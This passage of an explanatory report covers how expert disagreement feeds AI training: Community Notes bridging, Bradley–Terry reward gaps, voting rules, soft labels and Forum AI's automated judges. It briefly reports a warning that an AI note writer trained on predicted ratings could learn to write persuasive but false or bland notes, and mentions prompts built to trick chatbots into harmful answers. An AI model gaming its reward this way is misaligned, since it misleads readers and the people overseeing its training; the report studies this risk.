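The method assumes that people change their answers because they have seen a better argument, but they may also do so because they are outnumbered. Suppose five physicians put the chance that an answer about a drug is safe at 20%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 85%. The first knows that the drug can be dangerous for people with kidney disease. If the coordinator passes on her reason, the others can check it and lower their estimates. If the coordinator sends only the median of 75%, she may raise hers to 60%. The panel would then seem more united because it had discarded the most important fact. A coordinator can check for this by asking everyone who changes an answer which argument persuaded them.

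Each round also takes time, so Delphi suits questions that affect many answers, such as what a rubric should require or which gold labels to trust.

### Bridging: looking for agreement across camps

Some camps of experts will not converge, however many rounds they go through. Bridging is a way to look for verdicts they already share. In its simplest form, the platform calculates what share of each camp supports a statement and ranks statements by their lowest support in any camp. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which covers work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, calls this max-min agreement. A statement with 60% support in one camp and 55% in the other scores 55%, so it ranks above one with 90% and 20%, which scores 20%.

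This requires a list of who belongs to which camp. Community Notes, X's system of explanatory notes, infers the camps from past ratings. Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original title, describes the formula that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's own helpfulness, called its intercept. The last two symbols are viewpoint factors, one for the rater and one for the note. Their product is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The computer chooses all these numbers together to match the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. In the version that *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues,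 2026) describes, X displays a note if its intercept is at least 0.4.

Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint factor of +1 and 20 have a factor of −1. The general average is 0.3, no rater is especially lenient, and the penalty is small enough to ignore.

| | Rated helpful by the 80 | Rated helpful by the 20 | Rated helpful overall | Note's viewpoint factor | Note's intercept | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
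| First note | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.20 | No |
| Second note | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |

For the first note, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one. The viewpoint term accounts for most of the first note's popularity, so the note's intercept stays low. The second note has less support overall, but that support doesn't depend on viewpoint. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) checked this on real data from about 670,000 raters and found that the intercept separated published notes from rejected ones, while the viewpoint factor alone separated them no better than chance.

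Because of the penalty, a new rater starts with a viewpoint factor near zero and looks neutral. Goyal and colleagues note that ratings from apparently neutral people affect a note's score most, so people might exploit this by opening new accounts. Another weakness is that the formula gives every rater equal weight once it has allowed for viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues added a number for how closely each rater's scores follow a note's estimated quality, much as Dawid and Skene estimate reliability. On 45 million ratings from the months before the 2024 US election, their version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the original's accuracy on heavily rated notes. Nobody had independent labels for the notes, so "accuracy" here doesn't mean truth.

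Rewarding raters for agreeing with the outcome is riskier. In September 2022 Community Notes began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched each note's final status, and new contributors needed a minimum score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters in the minority camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. Other events may have contributed, but people who had been rating before the change shifted more than newcomers. An expert platform that pays or promotes reviewers for matching the consensus could lose dissenting opinions in the same way, and its operators could then mistake the result for agreement.

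### What Community Notes has achieved

The best evidence on accuracy comes from notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers judged 97% of a sample of 205 notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024). According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, the notes came from the year after December 2022, and the reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. This accuracy is impressive for volunteers, but it doesn't show how much bridging contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of displayed and rejected notes.

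The volunteers also cite professional fact-checkers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to them in at least 5% of English notes. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated not helpful.

Notes often arrive late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) measured a median of 15.3 hours from a post's publication to its first helpful note, and a mean of 65.7 hours because some notes took much longer. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a similar median of 18.1 hours and an average half-life of 6.25 hours for reposts. If reposting continues to halve at that rate, about 87% of reposts happen before a note appears at 18.1 hours. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite evidence that a note attached within 12 hours reduces reposts by about half, while one attached after about 48 hours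 reduces them by less than 10%.

Most notes never appear. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of about 30,000 notes on health never gathered enough votes to leave the "needs more ratings" category. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had broadly declined since May 2024. A shortage of raters seems to be much of the cause. In June 2026, 54% of the notes in the "needs more ratings" category had fewer than the ten ratings effectively required for display. A note may therefore go undisplayed because the camps disagreed about it or because hardly anyone rated it. An expert platform should record these two outcomes separately.

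Difficult claims may be at a disadvantage. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that the harder a claim was to check, the more often raters faulted the main note for missing key points, though they weren't significantly more likely to call it incorrect. The effect was small, but expert review is most useful for claims that are hard to check.

Readers also can't tell an approved post from one that nobody checked, because X doesn't display notes that confirm a post is accurate. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. Only 3.3% carried a displayed note. Grok judged 51.4% of posts true when it gave a clear verdict, although its verdicts are only a rough guide to the truth. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but X hid all of them under its rules. On a platform that reviews medical answers,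 a physician's confirmation that an answer is right is as useful as a warning.

Reusing notes could save raters' time. Arora and colleagues found that 140 of 340 claims with helpful notes on X also appeared on Bluesky, another social network. Their automated system matched existing notes to new posts, and 72.6% of its matches were correct. A feedback platform could similarly reuse verdicts when a model repeats an error in different words, but at that rate more than a quarter of the reused verdicts would be attached to the wrong answers.

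### Training AI writers on the ratings

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed using bridging to train AI note writers. A reward model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would score a draft. The developer would calculate the draft's likely intercept from those predictions and reward the writer for a high one. The researchers warned that the AI writer might learn to produce persuasive but false notes, or bland ones that offend nobody, and that too many notes could overwhelm the raters.

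X has since built much of this system, though people still decide which notes appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that uses two models, one of them trained on Community Notes data to write notes people will find helpful. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by AI.

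These figures come from the company's own staff and measure whether raters found the notes helpful, not whether the notes were true. The writer also uses predicted ratings to choose which posts to write about. A filter skips posts that seem unlikely to get a displayed note, and another model deletes drafts that get poor early ratings. On the largest list of candidate posts, the filter removed about a quarter of the posts for which people had written successful notes. This saves raters' time, but it could steer the writer away from claims that are false, important and hard to agree on.

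*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that vaguer statements did not win more support across opposing groups in four datasets from the opinion-gathering site Pol.is, and in some cases won less. This is some evidence that cross-group approval does not favor bland answers. However, human participants rated these statements, and a model trained directly for cross-group approval might still learn other ways to produce answers with little content.

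### Does agreement across camps track truth among experts?

Agreement between experts from rival schools is often better evidence than agreement within one school, because rivals are less likely to share a mistake. How much better depends on the second school. Suppose half of all answers are right, and reviewers from the first school judge 90% of them correctly. The platform shows an answer only if one reviewer from each school passes it.

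| Second school | Share of right answers displayed | Share of displayed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, with independent errors | 81% | 99% |
| Right 90% of the time, with the same errors as the first | 90% | 90% |
| No better than guessing | 45% | 90% |

In the last two rows, the displayed answers are no more accurate than if the platform had relied on the first school alone. When the second school is guessing, the platform also loses half of the right answers that the first school would have passed. Bridging gives each school nearly a veto, so the platform still has to check reviewers' competence before admitting them.

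Expert disputes also differ from the ones Community Notes was designed for. A rater's politics has no bearing on whether a vaccine note is accurate, so there is a good case for removing its influence on the ratings. Among lung specialists, the main division might be over whether to drain small collapsed lungs. If a new trial settled that question and only one side accepted the result, bridging would treat the correct verdict as that side's bias and hold it back.

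Bridging is better for finding what a model can safely say while a dispute is unresolved. Both schools could approve an answer that tells a patient with sudden breathlessness to seek urgent care and explains that doctors disagree about small collapses. The agreed wording on aspirin would probably pass for the same reason.

A platform would struggle to copy Community Notes' formula at first, because four or five reviews are too few to estimate a physician's viewpoint. Instead, it could ask reviewers which school of thought they follow and use max-min agreement. It could then use cases settled by later evidence to check whether answers approved by both schools were right more often than answers approved by a simple majority.

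## What is lost when split verdicts become a training signal?

When reviewers split over an answer, a platform can show readers both verdicts, but a developer who trains a model on those verdicts has to turn them into a number. The usual formula keeps the share of experts on each side but omits their reasons for disagreeing, and a common shortcut omits the share as well.

### From votes to a reward gap

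SciArena's ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model to give each language model a strength. Most reward models apply the same formula to individual answers, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the formula predicts how often people will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A gap of 0 between the rewards gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

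Suppose ten lung specialists compare two answers about a small collapsed lung. Answer A recommends a drain at once, answer B recommends waiting, and seven specialists prefer A. For each choice, the training procedure charges a penalty, which is larger the less likely the formula had made that choice. If P is the predicted chance of preferring A, the total is:

penalty = −7 ln(P) − 3 ln(1 − P)

A reward gap of 0 costs 6.9. A gap of 2 costs 7.3, because it treats the three dissenting choices as very unlikely. The lowest possible penalty, 6.1, comes when P equals the actual share, 0.7. The gap is then:

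r_A − r_B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The formula uses only the gap between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and two dangerous answers can have the same gap as two good ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the formula is popular because it makes training simple, and that it doesn't capture every reason why preferences vary.

The next stage of training can exaggerate the gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result of the standard procedure, which multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by exp(β × gap), where β sets how hard the developer pushes the model towards high rewards. If the model was equally likely to give either answer beforehand, it recommends the drain 70% of the time with β = 1, matching the experts, and 99% of the time with β = 5. Users then hardly ever see the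 answer that three in ten specialists preferred, even though the reward model recorded the split correctly.

### What an even split can mean

If five specialists choose each answer, the gap is ln(0.5/0.5), or zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by any β. As with the splits in HealthBench, the specialists could be choosing almost at random or could firmly disagree, but the training signal is the same in both cases. The model therefore keeps whichever tendency it learned earlier, perhaps from web pages.

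Halpern and colleagues review proofs that one comparison per person can't distinguish specialists who choose at random from those who belong to firm schools, while two can under fairly mild conditions. Suppose each specialist judges two different cases, each with one answer that recommends draining and one that recommends waiting. A specialist's two choices will favour the same treatment about half the time if specialists choose at random, and every time if they belong to firm schools.

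A developer can check this only by keeping a record of who gave each verdict. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that datasets with individual labels are scarce, and that HelpSteer2, a widely used collection of ratings, contains averaged scores with no record of who gave each rating.

### Replacing a split with its majority

Many developers take a majority vote before training, so a 7–3 split enters the training data as a win for A, just as a 10–0 result does. Without the three dissenting votes, widening the gap between the two answers' scores always lowers the penalty for that pair, and only the other training examples and the limits of the training procedure stop the gap from growing.

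The distortion also depends on the size of the panel. Suppose 70% of all lung specialists prefer draining, and the platform sends many similar questions to new panels drawn at random from the profession:

| Label used in training | Labels that favour draining | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every individual verdict | 70% | 0.85 |
| Majority of 5 specialists | 84% | 1.6 |
| Majority of 25 specialists | 98% | 4.0 |

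The split of opinion within the profession is the same in every row. A larger panel identifies the majority view more reliably, but it also removes the minority view from the training data.

With two reviewers, there may be no majority. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, two screened experts judged each pair of answers on a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* found that they disagreed 50.1% of the time, though they may not have preferred opposite answers in every case. When the experts disagree, a "majority" label depends on the developer's tie-breaking rule.

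Rankings of models can hide this problem. Two crowdworkers also judged every pair in MultiPref, and their labels often differed from the experts', yet both groups produced the same ranking of the six models. Errors on individual answers can cancel out in a ranking, but a reward model learns from the individual answers, so it is more exposed to those errors.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared majority labels with soft labels, which record the share of votes (0.7 for a 7–3 split), on four datasets with split votes. The results were mixed. For small reward models trained on MultiPref, majority labels gave higher accuracy than soft labels on one standard test (75.9% against 71.7%) and lower accuracy on another (57.1% against 59.3%).

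On the latter test, the researchers also scored the predicted probabilities by their squared error, as in Tetlock's forecasting competition. The reward model trained on majority labels scored 0.295 and the one trained on soft labels scored 0.236, where lower is better and answering "50%" every time would score 0.25. The majority-label model was therefore confident too often when it was wrong. When the researchers used it to train a language model, the quality of the answers, as judged by a larger reward model rather than by people, soon declined. They did not report such a decline for soft labels.

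### Why the compromise can win

When experts differ in ways the reward model has no data on, such as which school they belong to, the usual training on their pooled choices ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this result and calls such differences hidden context.

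Suppose five specialists rank three answers about a small collapsed lung. Answer A is to insert a drain at once, B is to send the patient to hospital so that a doctor there can decide, and C is to wait at home. Three specialists rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

A beats each rival by three votes to two, so it would win any two-way election. But B beats C by five votes to none. Counting every pairwise win gives A 3 + 3 = 6, B 2 + 5 = 7 and C 2 + 0 = 2, so B comes first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes gives rewards of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C:

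| Comparison | Experts who prefer the first answer | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Three rewards can't reproduce these votes, so the formula gets every percentage wrong, but it gets each answer's total right. For A, 60% + 60% and 42% + 78% both equal 120%. The penalty is lowest when each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so an answer with more wins must receive a higher reward.

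If the developer first takes the majority vote on each pair, A has two wins, B one and C none, so A ranks first. This seemingly routine data-cleaning step has changed what the model will tell patients. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues that training objectives act as voting rules in this way even when their designers meant to stay neutral.

B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five specialists rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the Borda count's strength, and note the usual criticism that it favours bland answers. If later evidence showed that patients like this one need a drain at once, the model would have been trained to prefer B even though a majority of the specialists had chosen the correct answer.

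Siththaranjan's proof assumes that the platform picks pairs at random and collects unlimited votes, and that the reward model can give each answer any reward. Real reward models do not meet the last condition because the same parameters score every answer. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that such a model can rank an answer below one that every expert considers worse. The Borda count is therefore a good guide to the direction in which pooling pushes a reward model, but it does not describe exactly what the model will learn.

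Pooling also ignores how much is at stake for each side. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from wealthier families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on their choices removes the information, which saves most users a few seconds but could keep a poorer student from attending college. An expert panel could make the same mistake if four physicians slightly preferred a shorter answer and the fifth knew that it omitted a warning about a fatal drug interaction. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of an answer from comparisons alone.

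### What voting theory adds

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should choose their voting rule deliberately. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

Its best-known result, Arrow's theorem, shows that there is no perfect rule to choose. With three or more options, a rule that always produces a consistent group ranking can't meet all of these conditions:

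- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person decides every outcome.

The Borda count violates the condition about pairs. B ranks above A when C is among the answers, but A beats B by three votes to two once C is removed. The reward can therefore depend on which other answers the developer showed the experts.

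Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three respected voting rules each pick a different winner. They propose having a jury of evaluators rank the answers to each prompt, combining the rankings with a stated rule, and training the model on the result. The rule could give experienced evaluators more weight. Outsiders could see and dispute the rule, but every prompt would need several experts instead of one.

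*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) tries a related method with simulated people. It estimates each person's preferences from 20 comparisons, then holds an explicit vote using one of four rules. Even with 20 comparisons, a simple pattern can fit a person's choices perfectly, and the estimate then grows without limit unless the method restrains it.

Adding near-identical options can also change which answer ranks first, a problem known from social choice theory. Suppose the model had produced four wordings of answer A instead of one, and the experts had no preference among them. Counting ties as half, each wording would have 13.5 wins and B would have 13. A would come first, although no expert had changed their mind about draining.

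Near-copies are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. In 79% of cases, a model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also tended to produce similar responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as the same advice.

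Experts who know how the developer counts votes can exploit the rule. In the collapsed-lung example, the three supporters of draining could pretend to rank B last. A would then have 6 wins, C 5 and B 4, so their favourite would come first. Numerical scores have a similar weakness. Conitzer and colleagues imagine one evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 while two others give it 6. He can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. The median stays at 6, so it is a safer choice where reviewers have strong loyalties.

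Majority preferences sometimes run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of rewards for the three answers can represent that. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that do without a reward and train the model to mix the competing answers in proportions that no alternative can beat on average. This preserves the disagreement and makes sense for poems or gift ideas, but in medicine two patients with the same condition could receive opposite advice by chance.

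### Keeping the share of votes

Soft labels are the easiest alternative to a majority vote. Training on every individual verdict has the same effect as using soft labels if each pair has the same number of reviewers. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that soft labels can preserve valid disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings.

A developer still has to decide how to calculate them. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) sets out two formulas, where c_A and c_B are the votes for each answer:

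simple share for A = c_A / (c_A + c_B)

softmax share for A = exp(c_A) / (exp(c_A) + exp(c_B))

If two reviewers both choose A, the simple share is 100%, which is too confident for such a small panel. The softmax share is 88%. At 8 votes to 2, the simple share is 80%, but the softmax share is 99.8%, which hides the minority almost as completely as a majority label. A developer could also use the probabilities from estimating each reviewer's reliability.

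Soft labels preserve reviewers' mistakes as well as their differences of opinion. If one physician in five misreads a dose and approves a dangerous answer, the label gives the safe answer only an 80% probability of being better. A model trained to match that label exactly would give the dangerous dose a fifth of the time. For such mistakes, a second check followed by a firm label is much safer.

### Predicting a range of rewards

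A reward model can also predict how much opinions about an answer vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to give each answer an average reward, μ, and a spread, σ. The chance that people prefer A is then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

One study trained a reward model on choices from two groups of raters, one instructed to choose the more helpful answer and the other the less harmful one. The model was not given the instruction each rater had followed. When it was trained on each group separately, differences between the answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in predicted rewards, compared with 53% when it was trained on the combined data. The drop showed that the combined data lacked important information. A split between two schools of physicians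 might cause a similar drop.

A developer can also use the spread to make training more cautious. The researchers tested their reward models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful information. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted a range of scores, and rated each answer by the lowest 1% of that range, did so 13.4% of the time. It was slightly less accurate at picking helpful answers to harmless prompts (66.2% against 68.2%).

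But comparisons alone can't determine the range. Fang and colleagues point out that doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They solve this by also collecting two rough quality labels, such as whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good.

Suppose 84% of experts rate one answer at least acceptable and 16% rate it good, while for another answer the figures are 69% and 31%. If "acceptable" starts at a reward of −1 and "good" at +1, and rewards are normally distributed, both answers have an average reward of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Experts comparing the two answers directly would split evenly, so only the "acceptable" and "good" labels show that the second answer divides opinion more.

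With these labels, the accuracy of reward models trained on MultiPref rose on one test from 71.7% with soft labels alone to between 78% and 82%. On the other test, the two reported versions scored 56.3% and 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% for soft labels alone. The extra labels came from other AI models, so part of the gain may reflect what those models had already learned. A platform could ask its own experts for the labels at little extra cost per answer.

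Caution also has a drawback, because an answer that most specialists consider excellent and a few strongly oppose will lose to one that everybody finds mediocre. That may be right for drug doses, but it would discourage a model from giving useful advice that competent doctors disagree about.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

When experts split into two schools, a developer can train a separate reward model for each. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group people by background or by their pattern of choices. Separate reward models work best when something about the user determines which standard applies. For example, British and American guidance on aspirin differs, so a language model could use the reward model for the country where the patient lives.

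It works less well when the schools disagree about the same patient. Someone must then choose the school, and a patient who could choose sensibly would have little need for the chatbot. Halpern and colleagues also warn that tailoring a model to each user can reinforce that user's existing views.

Learning an individual's standard from a few verdicts is also difficult. Lin and colleagues found that a model trained separately on each expert exactly matched that expert's scores for business proposals 22% to 46% of the time. When they adjusted the model to an expert's professional background instead, 42% of its scores were still at least two points off.

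Some disagreements can be handled without a separate reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that people often disagree about how long an answer should be, how to organise it, or how to word a refusal. Users can choose the length and layout they prefer with a setting.

### Leaving disputed answers out

Discarding disputed items takes little effort and keeps many mistakes out of the training data, but it would remove 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench and about half of the expert comparisons in MultiPref. The reward model would then be trained least on the questions where patients most need care.

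Some evidence suggests that reward models already struggle with disputed answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of responses to open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time", with 25 people judging each item. They compared these judgements with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four automated judges. All three kinds of score tracked the average human rating less closely where people disagreed most or where responses were of similar quality.

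The researchers suspect this happens because developers train mostly on examples where people agree, though they didn't test that by training on disputed ones. Part of the drop may also be statistical, because strongly disputed responses tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, and small differences between them are harder for any model to predict. The raters weren't specialists in the subjects of the requests, and metaphors have no right answer, so the effect might be much larger or smaller when lung specialists judge treatments.

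### Rewarding an answer that reports the dispute

When experts still disagree after checking the facts, the best answer may be one that describes their disagreement. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing several answers that together represent the voters and listing them in one reply. The agreed wording on aspirin similarly covers two American guidelines. A developer could add such an answer to the options that experts compare, or reward a model for naming each position and its source.

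A reward for reporting disputes needs a matching penalty for inventing them. Suppose experts disagree on 20 questions out of 100, and the model earns one point each time it correctly reports a dispute. It could collect all 20 points by writing "experts disagree" every time. If it also lost a point for each invented dispute, giving that answer every time would score 20 − 80 = −60. The developer therefore needs both settled and disputed questions in the training data, and a record of which is which. A reply that gives a view more or less weight than it is due should also lose points.

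None of these methods handles missing information well. If two physicians disagree because the patient wrote only "emphysema", the model can't learn what to ask from a soft label of 50%. The platform can add the missing fact to the question and collect new verdicts, or leave the question unchanged and reward the model for asking which kind of emphysema the patient has.

The table matches each treatment to the cause of the split that it suits best.

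| Treatment | Suits splits caused by | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Mistakes, if they are rare and independent | Erases real disagreement |
| Soft label | A mixture of causes that nobody has sorted out | Preserves mistakes, and can't tell indifference from firm opposition |
| Predicted range of rewards | Hidden differences between reviewers that the developer wants to find | Needs extra quality labels, and can penalise good answers that divide experts |
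| Separate rewards by group | Different standards that depend on the user, such as national guidance | Few verdicts per group, and someone must choose the group |
| Discarding the item | Missing information that nobody can supply | Less training on hard questions |
| Rewarding a report of the dispute | Different standards that apply to the same user | Longer answers, and a risk of invented disputes |
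| Adding the missing fact, or rewarding a question about it | Missing information | Another round of review |

A platform often won't know why its reviewers disagreed. A soft label is then a reasonable default, because it requires the developer to assume less than a majority label does. Where a wrong answer could injure someone, it is worth paying for another review to find out whether a reviewer made a mistake, such as misreading a dose.

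## Can experts' standards be written down for an automated judge?

A developer can afford a second expert review for a few dangerous answers, but not for a whole training run. In a small medical experiment in *Judging the Judges* (the paper by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, not the formatting study with the same title), a model wrote 6,400 answers in a single run. A physician who spent three minutes on each answer would need 320 hours, while two automated judges scored them all for $4.46.

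An automated judge is a good substitute for experts only if their written standard captures what they look for and the model applies it as they would.

### Forum AI's method

Goldfarb and colleagues describe how Forum AI, the company whose entry test for experts appeared earlier, builds a judge:

1. Senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, look at real model answers. Interviewers ask what they notice, what they compare the answer with, and which changes would alter their verdict. The company has spent several hundred hours on these interviews.
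2. A small in-house group turns the transcripts into draft standards. Each standard has a rating scale and a space for reasons, and the group revises it until outside experts can apply it consistently.
3. Other experts, most of whom had no part in writing the standards, label a set of answers without seeing one another's verdicts. If their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is below 0.67, senior experts look for ambiguous wording and revise it.
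4. A senior expert settles each split. Where competent people simply disagree, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. The results are the gold labels.
5. Engineers adjust the automated judge to match the gold labels. The standards stay fixed at this stage, so nobody can raise the judge's score by changing what the experts meant.
6. The company tests the judge on answers it kept out of the tuning.

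Its first judges assess AI answers about news and politics. One sorts each cited source into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets. Another follows a flowchart to decide whether an answer is neutral, starting with what the user asked for. If a user asks for the best case for a carbon tax, a one-sided answer passes and a refusal fails, but the one-sided answer fails if the user asks whether a carbon tax is a good idea. With only an instruction to "be neutral", the judge would have had to infer this difference.

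### How to read the judge's score

Goldfarb and colleagues report how well the judge matches the gold labels as an F1 score, which combines two kinds of success. Suppose experts class 20 of 150 cited sources as think-tank reports and the other 130 as journalism. The judge labels 25 sources as think-tank reports and is right about 15 of them. Its precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 15/25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of the real think-tank reports it found, is 15/20, or 75%. F1 is then:

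F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

A judge needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. If it called all 150 sources think-tank reports, its recall would be 100% but its precision only 13%, and its F1 would be about 0.24.

The same calculation for journalism gives 0.94. The plain average of the two categories' scores, called macro F1, is 0.80. The weighted average, which counts each category by its size, is 0.90 because most of the sources are journalism. A weighted score can therefore hide poor results on a rare category. The headline figures for Forum AI's judges are weighted, and the table adds the macro scores.

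| Standard | Agreement between two experts (alpha, with 95% range) | Judge's weighted F1 | Judge's macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 (0.52–0.83) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 (0.60–0.83) | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Political lean of answers that aren't neutral | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The experts' agreement on political lean fell just short of the company's minimum of 0.67. Under the company's rule, the standard for political lean needs more work before anyone relies on a judge that applies it. Goldfarb and colleagues say they are still revising it.

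HealthBench also uses a model to grade answers. OpenAI reported a macro F1 of 0.709 for this grader, near the top of the range for the benchmark's physicians, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

Forum AI's macro scores are higher, but its judges probably had an easier test. Recognising a newspaper takes less judgement than deciding whether a reply asks a patient for enough information. Forum AI also compares its judges with one adjudicated label per item, rather than with each expert's verdict. When two physicians disagree, as they did on 22.5% of cases, a grader can match only one of them, so even the best possible grader would match only about 89% of physicians' individual verdicts.

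### How strong is the evidence?

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that their judges reproduce expert consensus about as well as experts agree with each other. But they report agreement among experts as alpha and the judges' agreement with the consensus as F1, so readers can't compare the two directly.

For neutrality, the experts' alpha can be roughly converted into a percentage of agreement. About 100 of the 159 test answers failed the standard, so two experts marking at random at that rate would agree about 53% of the time. An alpha of 0.72 then means that the experts agreed on about 87% of answers. Whenever they split, the adjudicator had to side with one of them, so the average expert matched the final label about 93% of the time, compared with 86% for the judge. By this estimate, the judge departed from the final label about twice as often as an expert did. The comparison somewhat favours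 the experts, because their own verdicts helped to set the label.

Only two experts labelled each test set, and another pair might have agreed less. Each test had only about 100 to 160 items, so the plausible range for neutrality extends below the 0.67 minimum.

The researchers work for the company that offers the service. They argue that AI developers "cannot credibly grade their own homework", and the same objection applies to a company that tests its own judges. Forum AI sensibly keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't tune their models to them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

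The paper's strongest claim is that a capable model can't replace the experts' input. The researchers tested this by asking two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write their own rubrics for source quality. The agents saw example answers and citations but none of the gold labels, and could revise once. The expert-guided judge reached a kappa of 0.79 with the experts on identifying bad sources, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code.

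This comparison was harder for the agents than it needed to be, because they had never seen the experts' categories that defined a bad source. The expert-guided judge had both the written standards and the labels, so the result doesn't show which of the two helped. A fairer test would give one agent only the standards and another only the labels. The researchers call their comparison preliminary and plan further tests of this kind. Even the expert-guided judge agreed only modestly with experts about which whole answers had better sources (rank correlation 0.37).

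Reducing each split between experts to one gold label is another weakness, which Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge. A judge tuned to those labels learns to give a firm verdict on answers that divided the experts, just as a reward model does when trained on majority votes. The company plans to mark ambiguous cases so that it can test whether models recognise them.

Forum AI has not yet published results for its third standard, factual accuracy. The judge for this standard has to extract each claim from an answer and check it against evidence. The emphysema answer would need such a judge, because its tone and sources could be faultless while its advice about surgery was wrong.

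### Sending experts the cases that divide models

Experts spend a lot of time writing a standard, much of it on clear cases. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tried to direct experts to the difficult cases. They used transcripts of tutoring sessions, in which each remark needed a label for the tutor's strategy. Two experts had written a quick first guide to the labels, then met weekly for six months to improve it.

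The researchers went back to the first version of the guide and had six language models use it to label 6,595 remarks. They scored the disagreement on each remark with a measure called normalised entropy:

disagreement = −Σ p log₂(p) / log₂(6)

Here p is the share of models that chose a given label, and the sum runs over all the labels chosen. The score is 0 if all six models agree, 0.25 if one chooses a different label from the other five, 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels, and 1 if they choose six different labels.

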